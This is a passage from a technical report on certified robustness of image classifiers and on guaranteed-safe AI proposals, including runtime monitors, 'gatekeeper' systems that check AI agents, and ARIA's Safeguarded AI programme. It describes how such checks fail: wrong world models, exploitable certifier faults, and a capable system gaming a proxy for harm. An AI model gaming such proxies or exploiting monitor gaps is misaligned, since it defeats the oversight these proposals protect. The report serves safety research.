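The other usual test limits the straight-line length of the change to 36 levels, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.65 of a level. The ℓ∞ test allows changes up to 12 times as long, which probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of percentages. Hu and colleagues collected the following figures in their paper on LipNeXt, the newest network in the table. The certificates are again deterministic.

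| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | No | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
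| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

All of these are Lipschitz networks, which differ mainly in how they keep their layers orthogonal or nearly orthogonal. From the first row to the last, certified accuracy rose by 20 points and clean accuracy by 18. The gap between the two narrowed only from 13 points to 11, so the networks improved mostly by classifying more images correctly.

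A designer can also raise certified accuracy at one radius by giving up accuracy elsewhere. At three times the radius (108/255), a 2022 network called AOL certified 49.0% of the images, while the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, certified 43.3%. But AOL's clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

### ImageNet with deterministic certificates

Deterministic results on ImageNet came later. Altstidl and colleagues still left ImageNet out of their 2024 experiments because the guarantees there were comparatively low and LiResNet, the residual network with linear blocks described earlier, was the only one of the deterministic methods that supported it. The table gives the record at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

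| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| January 2026 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
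| January 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Certified accuracy rose by 6.2 points in about three years. LipNeXt's share of that gain depends on whether the BRONet it is compared with was trained on generated images. The larger LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses them. BRONet trained with generated images comes within 0.5 points of the larger LipNeXt, with about a twenty-third of the parameters. Generated images might also improve LipNeXt, but Hu and colleagues report no such result on ImageNet.

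Clean accuracy rose by 11.4 points, nearly twice as much as certified accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that were also certified fell from 77% for LiResNet to 72% for the larger LipNeXt.

This is clearer at an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is about seven times as large. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for that radius, all without generated images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
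|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023 design) | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

From LiResNet to LipNeXt, clean accuracy more than doubled, while certified accuracy rose by just over half. The share of correct answers that were certified fell from about three-quarters to 55%.

LipNeXt could grow to 2 billion parameters because it reduced the computation needed for training. Many earlier designs stored ordinary weights and converted them into orthogonal matrices at every training step. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every step, which keeps it orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly would be slow, but the steps in training a large network are so small that a short approximation is accurate enough. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications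 per update. Small errors build up, so the procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images. On the same hardware, the 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass, while BRONet, with less than a tenth of the parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

### ImageNet with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has certified far more of ImageNet, though each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. All figures in this table are for ℓ2 balls.

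| Year | Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Classifier trained on noisy images | 49% | 37% |
| 2022 | Denoiser and ready-made classifier | 71% | 54% |
| 2025 | Denoiser and classifier trained on badly denoised images | 74% | 64% |

The first row is the original result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. They needed a classifier that could recognise photographs through heavy noise, so they trained one on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The certificate remains valid because a denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier.

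The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They point out that the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. For each training image, they searched for noise the denoiser would handle especially badly, then trained the classifier on the result.

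The 2025 gain is less certain than it looks. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In their own comparison, the 2022 method also reached 62% at a radius of 0.5, not 71%. They used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues and may have added more noise, which could account for the difference.

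They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image at an error rate of 0.1%, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ by the calculation given earlier. They could not certify a radius above 1.6 with σ = 0.5, so they needed σ = 1 for a radius of 2 or more. At σ = 1, clean accuracy fell from 79% to 68%, and certified accuracy was 40% at a radius of 2 and 29% at a radius of 3.

At a radius of 1, smoothing's certified accuracy of 64% is almost three times LipNeXt's 22.4%. One likely reason is that smoothing can start from the best classifier available. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the classifier Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate before any noise was added. A Lipschitz network has to learn the whole task within its restrictions, and LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

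Smoothing achieves its advantage with more computation per certificate. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million on each of the 10,000 copies, while LipNeXt needs one run. The computation required for smoothing may fall. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certifying images almost ten times faster.

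### What larger networks add

The clearest data on model size come from Hu and colleagues, who trained LipNeXt on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They kept the network at 32 layers and widened it in steps that each roughly doubled the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 128 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
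| 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Sixteen times the parameters is four doublings, so the average gain was

$$\frac{30.0 - 22.9}{4} \approx 1.8 \text{ points per doubling.}$$

The individual gains were 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, with no sign of slowing. If each further doubling added the same amount, reaching 60% would take

$$\frac{60 - 30.0}{1.775} \approx 17 \text{ doublings,}$$

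which means about 120,000 times as many parameters, or roughly 120 trillion.

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because the straight line for clean accuracy would rise from 51.7% to 99% over the same 17 doublings and then pass 100%, so at least one of the two lines has to bend. The result also depends heavily on the choice of data. With all 1,000 classes, the only available doubling, from 1 to 2 billion parameters, added 1.3 points at the same radius. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 29 doublings and a network with 10^18 parameters, some 8,000 times the first estimate.

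Larger networks also need more training data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, a known effect of training a robust network on too few images. Training with generated images removed the problem. The 400-class test used a fixed set of photographs, and nobody knows how large the network would have to be for certified accuracy to fall there too.

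The calculation could also err in the other direction, because it assumes that only size changes. In the 1,000-class record, generated images alone raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points at a radius of 36/255. LipNeXt's last doubling in size added less than a third as much at that radius, 0.9 points. A better architecture could also raise accuracy at every size.

The gain from adding parameters also depends on where they are added. With the width fixed at 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues also list the 128-layer network in a comparison of networks with 1 billion parameters, where its certified accuracy is 28.9% instead of 26.8%. They do not explain this 2.1-point difference, which is larger than the average gain from doubling the network's size.

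### Generated training images

The unlimited training images that an image generator can supply have helped certified networks less predictably than they have helped adversarial training. Altstidl and colleagues tested four Lipschitz designs on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 to 10 million images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. All four designs improved. The largest LOT model, for example, went from 64.4% to 69.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

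After the first million generated images, however, adding more brought mostly negligible gains. This held for both small and large networks, in contrast to earlier findings on adversarial training. A network improved more when the extra images did more to narrow the gap between its accuracy on training images and on test images, so more images of the same kind help little once most of that gap is gone.

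SortNet behaved the same way. Its usual training includes dropout, which switches off random units to stop a network from memorising its training images. Removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% when training used no generated images, but raised it slightly, from 41.3% to 41.7%, when it did. The generated images therefore seem to have served the same purpose as dropout. A method based on interval bounds did much worse with generated images than without them, and Altstidl and colleagues concluded that it was a poor candidate for scaling.

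Generated images have helped later networks more. In the CIFAR-10 table above, BRONet gains 7.7 points from them, and the largest LipNeXt depends on them. Both networks came with new training methods as well as new architectures, so the early limit may have reflected the networks of the time. A review of Lipschitz networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, cites a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. That rate cannot hold for all generated images, because LOT had about 100 times the original number of images, or nearly seven doublings, and gained less than 5 points in total. A generator trained only on the original photographs may add less information than new photographs would.

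Adversarial training has used far more data and computing power than certified training. According to Brau and colleagues, the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, from a network trained on 300 million different generated images with more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it also fitted a formula to their results, which predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90% and that reaching this level would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times as many. Empirical methods are well ahead of certified ones, but if the formula is right, they will not reach full robustness either.

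### Dividing up the shortfall

The ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 has both certified and empirical records, so the missing accuracy can be roughly divided into two parts. Clean accuracy minus empirical robust accuracy is the loss from requiring robustness. Empirical robust accuracy minus certified accuracy is an upper bound on the further loss from requiring proof, because the empirical figure can overstate true robust accuracy.

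Ordinary networks now classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so clean accuracy can be rounded to 100%. Brau and colleagues do not state a norm or radius for the 74%, so the calculation assumes an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual setting for adversarial training. The certified accuracy is SortNet's 41.8%.

| Step | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of the best ordinary networks | about 100% | |
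| Best empirical robust accuracy | 74% | about 26 points, cost of robustness |
| Certified accuracy of SortNet | 41.8% | about 32 points, at most the cost of proof |

The three figures belong to three different networks. SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.8%, so it classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than the adversarially trained network does under attack. That shortfall accounts for 19 of the 32 points in the last row. The other 13 points come from images that SortNet classifies correctly but the certifier rejects. Most of the gap at this radius therefore comes from using a network whose robustness is easy to prove.

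Some of the gap between the certified network and the adversarially trained one may exist because the certified network was trained with less compute and data. Altstidl and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics card, with at most 10 million generated images. A certified network trained with the same resources as the adversarially trained one might narrow the gap, although the early results on generated images give little reason to expect that SortNet would.

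At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, requiring a proof cannot lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 as much. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 81.7%, about 18 points below a perfect score. Errors on unaltered images account for 7 of those points, which leaves about 11 for robustness and proof together.

On ImageNet at the same radius, the shortfall is much larger. An ordinary classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy is 47 points ahead of LipNeXt's certified 41.2%. About 32 of those points come from LipNeXt's lower accuracy on unaltered images, and about 16 from images it classifies correctly but can't certify. The comparison is rough because the two networks were also trained differently, but robustness at such a small radius is unlikely to require so many errors.

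### Random seeds and faulty certifiers

Gains of a few points mean little if repeating the same training gives very different results. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random elements of training such as the starting weights. They then tried to prove each network robust on the same 100 images, with five minutes per image.

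The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars and found standard deviations of up to 11.8 points.

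Picking the best seed may not solve the problem. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and compared how well each network did on the two halves. The correlation was about 0.97 on the MNIST images but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images, so a good result there depended much more on the choice of test images.

Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claim improvements in certified robustness, including those on LipNeXt and on generated images. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that such results are probably unconvincing.

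That goes too far for the networks in the tables above. The ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the bounds tight. The spread was also widest at a radius where about half of the proofs succeed, so a small difference between networks can change the result in many cases. Certified training and Lipschitz networks work directly on the quantity the certifier measures, so their results may vary much less. Le and Cao did not test this, and LipNeXt's two figures for one configuration suggest a difference of 2 points is possible. The rise from 35.0% to 41.2% on ImageNet is probably real, but the half-point difference between BRONet and LipNeXt is too small to rank them.

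Errors in the certifier are a separate concern. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable faults in the program that certifies GloRo, a forerunner of LiResNet. In one demonstration, the program certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. LiResNet uses power iteration. LipNeXt does not depend on it, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that its constant is then only as reliable as that arithmetic. They do not claim that any published ImageNet figure is wrong.

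### Verifying networks built by others

The designers of the networks in the tables wanted proofs from the start. A separate line of work tries to verify networks after they are finished, and its main public test is the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each year the organisers give competing programs networks and properties in a standard format, with a time limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Le and Cao. It combines linear bound propagation with splitting ReLUs into cases, and uses a graphics card to work on thousands of cases at once.

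It solves most of the problems it can solve at all within five minutes. Le and Cao report that the number solved in the 2025 competition levelled off after that, so more time helps little. The 2025 organisers also found that rounding can make the same verification give different answers on different hardware.

The networks are small by current standards. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe several in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. One from the 2022 competition classifies MNIST digits with layers of 256 units and has 1.5 megabytes of weights. One from 2023 is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with about 75,000 parameters. The largest they tested is a CIFAR-100 network from 2024 with about 95 megabytes of weights, or about 24 million parameters at the usual four bytes each. LipNeXt has more than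 80 times as many parameters.

Transformers are also hard for Lipschitz methods. Attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so a small change can have an arbitrarily large effect if the input is large enough. Ordinary attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

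Memory also limits α,β-CROWN, because the standard program keeps the whole network and all its bounds on one graphics card. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading the load over two cards, one of which divided both the weights and the bound calculations. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, each card lacked information needed for tight linear bounds, so the program had to use interval bounds for some layers. On one six-layer MNIST network, the bounds moved by more than 700 units, which left them sound but far too wide to prove much.

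The second way divided only the stored weights and put each layer back together when the calculation reached it. The bounds stayed exactly the same, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks. But this saving applied only to bound propagation without case-splitting. With case-splitting, α,β-CROWN adjusts a separate slope for each ReLU in each case and has to keep all of these slopes in memory. For the MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the program handled 4,096 cases at a time, so dividing the weights between two cards saved no measurable memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name dividing the slopes as the next step.

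## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals set out to verify

A robustness certificate concerns the label a network gives an image. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI aim for guarantees about an AI system's effects on its surroundings, such as whether a vehicle hits someone. Stating such a guarantee requires a mathematical description of those surroundings, which a norm-ball certificate doesn't need.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

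The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues has three components: a mathematical model of the world (the world model), a statement of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification) and a verifier. The verifier's guarantee depends on the world model being right. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The framework doesn't restrict how developers build the AI, so a network that nobody can interpret may qualify if the verifier can establish that the network or its output meets the specification.

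The paper ranks approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales have different lengths.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc tests |
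| 2 | Learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic with neural components for some concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
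| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | Level 7 plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
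| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, which can miss failures, and levels 6 and 7 give no bound at any finite time. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people need to understand only that program.

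A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. A level 10 proof relative to a level 1 simulator would establish exactly how the system behaves in the simulator, which might be wrong about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering *n* steps will satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least

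$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. The true probability may be much higher, since many modelling errors do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying some systems for a limited time and verifying them again before they continue, which also reduces how much each proof has to cover.

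Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and other systems in well-understood environments. For settings such as the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to learn or write the model, and they acknowledge the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of the people around it. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose specifying a set of possible actions without assigning probabilities, so the verifier must prove safety for each one. A road model, for example, could let a pedestrian step in any direction at up to a fixed speed.

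Specifications are routine in narrow settings, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. But proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict what happens when people follow the advice. Replacing harm with something easier to measure is risky because a capable system may find actions that score well on the substitute and still do harm.

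### How a verifier handles one decision

Control engineers already use a similar design on a small scale. In the Simplex Architecture, an unverified advanced controller runs the system, and a decision module can switch between it and a simpler backup controller. The original version requires a proof in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard to obtain for many systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Neither controller needs a proof, because the decision module checks every plan while the system is running.

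The design predates Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, but its parts correspond to them. The world model is a function that computes the system's next state from its current state, a command and a disturbance such as wind. The specification is a set of admissible states, and the verifier is the decision module. Each decision takes five steps.

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with that command and then tries to reach safety.
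3. The decision module checks that the plan keeps the system in admissible states under every disturbance in the model, including if the last command repeats forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the decision module keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

The check requires only that the system be able to recover after carrying out the proposed command. It does not cover whether the command is sensible or brings the system closer to its goal.

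Suppose a cart is moving at 10 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away. Each second, it can change its speed by up to 5 metres per second, and it holds the new speed until the next second. It starts with a stored plan to brake to a halt. A faulty advanced controller always proposes 10 metres per second, and the backup controller extends each proposal with braking to 5 and then to 0.

| Second | Distance to wall | Distance left if the cart follows the new plan | Decision | Speed carried out |
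|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 15 m | Accept | 10 m/s |
| 2 | 20 m | 5 m | Accept | 10 m/s |
| 3 | 10 m | None, the cart hits the wall | Reject | 5 m/s, from the stored plan |
| 4 | 5 m | None, the cart hits the wall | Reject | 0 m/s, from the stored plan |

The cart stops 5 metres from the wall, although the advanced controller never proposed braking. Mehmood and colleagues proved that any such system stays safe, whatever its two controllers produce, if it starts with a safe plan and its decision module accepts only safe plans. The proof is by induction. Carrying out one step of a safe plan leaves a safe remainder, and the decision module replaces that remainder only with another safe plan.

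A decision module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second one, which states when the advanced controller keeps full control. The advanced controller's commands must always leave a way to recover, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan. The second theorem therefore requires the module's check to be complete as well as sound, whereas the safety theorem requires only soundness.

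If a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and the system follows the stored plan, so a time-out may slow the system but does not endanger it. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft caused a collision when they had direct control, but under the black-box design, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

All of this depends on the model. If ice on the track meant that the cart could slow by only 2 metres per second each second, a decision module that assumed 5 would still accept the same two plans. The cart would start braking 10 metres from the wall and hit it within two seconds. If the model allowed for any braking strength between 2 and 5, the module would prevent the crash by making the cart brake in the first second, but it would also do this on a dry track.

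Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want deployed systems to monitor for signs that the world model is wrong and to have a trustworthy backup. For a self-driving car, they suggest a smaller core specification that makes weaker assumptions about the environment and applies outside the modelled scenarios. Mehmood and colleagues note that there must be a safe state the backup can bring the system to. A car can pull over, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can circle until people intervene. The equivalent for an AI that sends messages or trades shares is less clear, since stopping does not undo what it has already done.

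### Proofs about different objects

In the cart example, the verifier proves a property of the plan without examining the controller that proposed it. Other proposals apply the same approach to outputs other than commands. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that would screen DNA sequences before synthesis and accept one only if its risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound, regardless of which network proposed it.

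Other proposals concern software that AI writes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a C program into Rust, with a proof that both versions behave the same way and that the Rust version lacks certain security flaws. The AI's output is an ordinary program, so existing proof methods apply once someone has written the specification.

The main obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), estimates that verifying the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA expects AI to speed this up. It cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which general-purpose language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in the verification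 language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. An unreliable AI can do this work because a small checker rejects any faulty proof.

The checker can't determine whether the specification is adequate. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a list of expected attacks may omit real ones. Its proposal also excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks that need no phishing, social engineering or tampering with suppliers account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

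Verified software can still fail if an attacker interferes with the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) with a proposal for provably compliant systems, which would extend specifications down to the physical level. The simplest parts, such as sensors and memory devices, would come with proofs based on physics and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Early applications could include DNA synthesizers that provably can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A proof about such a chip would hold regardless of which neural network it runs. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary software, perhaps by using automated tools to extract the algorithm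 a network has learned and rewrite it as verifiable code.

Some proposals do require proofs about a trained network. In *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis published in May 2026 for ARIA's programme of that name, Ammann considers a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the network keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, so she proposes neural certificates. These are mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property and which are much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, like an amount of energy. If the number keeps falling by enough, the system must settle.

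Suppose a system's state *x* is its deviation from a target and the network adds a correction π(*x*) at each step. The size of the deviation, |*x*|, can serve as the certificate if it shrinks at every step. For positive *x*, this means that

$$|x + \pi(x)| < |x| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -2x < \pi(x) < 0$$

A neural certificate turns a question about long-term behaviour into one about a single step, but the verifier still has to bound the network's output for every state in the region it covers. Bound propagation addresses this kind of problem.

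A whole system may be easier to specify than each of its learned parts, a point Dalrymple and colleagues take from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues (2022). Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in every possible picture, but engineers can define what it means for a vehicle to avoid a collision. To prove that the vehicle meets this requirement, they break it into smaller requirements on the vehicle's parts. Since some parts have no specification of their own, Seshia and colleagues developed techniques that infer interface contracts, which state what each part needs from the others and what it provides to them.

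The table summarises these proposals and adds norm-ball certificates for comparison. The grouping and the last column are this report's interpretation, since Dalrymple and colleagues do not divide the field this way.

| Object | Property | Source of the proof | Must someone analyse the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output or plan | Acting on it keeps the modelled world acceptable | Check of each output against a world model | No |
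| Software that AI writes | The program meets its specification | Search by AI, followed by a small proof checker | No |
| Hardware or device | The device cannot perform forbidden operations | Proofs about the design, down to physics | No |
| Trained network as controller | The controlled system stays safe or settles | Neural certificate, found by training and then checked | Yes |
| Whole system with learned parts | The system avoids a defined harm | Proofs about the parts and the contracts between them | Only if the proof relies on how a learned part behaves |
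| Classifier on a norm ball, deterministic certificate | The label stays the same | Bounds calculated from the weights | Yes |
| Smoothed classifier on a norm ball | The label stays the same, with a small chance of error | Votes on noisy copies of the input | No |

### Where a norm-ball certificate fits

Dalrymple and colleagues do not assign norm-ball certificates a level, so the levels given here are also an interpretation. The specification is at level 3 because people wrote it by hand for a limited property that is easy to express formally. A deterministic certificate corresponds to a level 9 verifier if the program that issues it is sound, since it proves that no input in the ball changes the label. Randomized smoothing is closer to level 8 because it reaches a conclusion with a known error rate after a finite number of samples.

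The world model is harder to place, because levels 0 and 5 both lack one. Level 5 fits the certificate itself, since a fixed network's output on a given set of inputs is the same in every possible world. Level 0 better fits the certificate's usual role in a safety argument, because the argument depends on the assumption that no attack or accident will move the input outside the ball, which no certificate proves.

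A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign, for instance, does not establish that a car will stop. To show that, an engineer must also model how signs appear to the camera in snow or at dusk and how the car responds to the label. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification without a world model can only relate inputs to outputs, whereas safety usually depends on outcomes.

The record of certified accuracy is therefore evidence about verifying trained networks against a simple specification, but not about how hard it is to build a world model or specify harm.

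### What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has built

ARIA's £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, initially aimed for something close to the full framework. Its notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, describes a plan to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would create formal languages and tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to Ammann, successful demonstrations were meant to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

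ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the machine-learning part, worth £18 million, and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably appear anyway. He also thought ARIA would, more likely than not, have selected none of the applicants.

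ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of work on physical applications, but let first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. The applications part had nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants the programme to make society more resilient.

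As of late 2026, the programme's main application is cybersecurity, where the proofs concern software and hardware rather than the AI that helps produce them. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out an eight-week cycle in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks matter because a component with a valid proof can still fail in ways its specification doesn't cover.

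Few results are finished so far, and ARIA describes the toolkit as still being built and tested. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 projects on the underlying theory, 15 active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. One of the closed projects, on faster calculations for verifying neural networks, was the only one of the 22 with neural networks in its title. ARIA does not say whether it ended as planned.

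The most concrete work ARIA describes on a physical application is a team's library and mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and is working with companies to build and test AI tools based on the models. Ammann still lists a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller as a possible application, but one to attempt once the tools have matured. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

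## The case for reading the record as a proof of concept

ARIA has turned towards ordinary software, but proofs about trained networks remain one route to guaranteed-safe AI. The record of certified robustness may be a sign that this route can work. The argument below is pieced together from several sources, because no single author sets it out in full.

1. People can already prove useful properties of trained neural networks.
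2. A valid proof holds against every future attack on the property it covers.
3. Designing networks to be provable has extended what people can prove.
4. Guarantees for learned systems are therefore an engineering problem, which better tools and designs can gradually solve.

The claim about valid proofs is a matter of logic, while the claims about usefulness and design depend on evidence. The conclusion also assumes that the gains will carry over to larger systems and more demanding properties.

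### Early hopes for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* (2018) that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because one catastrophic failure could do irreversible damage. He saw adversarial training, interpretability (understanding how a network works internally) and verification as promising but unfinished ways to prevent such failures. In *Towards Robust and Verified AI* (2019), Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind described three ways to deal with bugs in learned models: testing whether a model meets a specification, training it to do so, and proving that it does. They added that automated tools for real-world systems still needed a lot of work.

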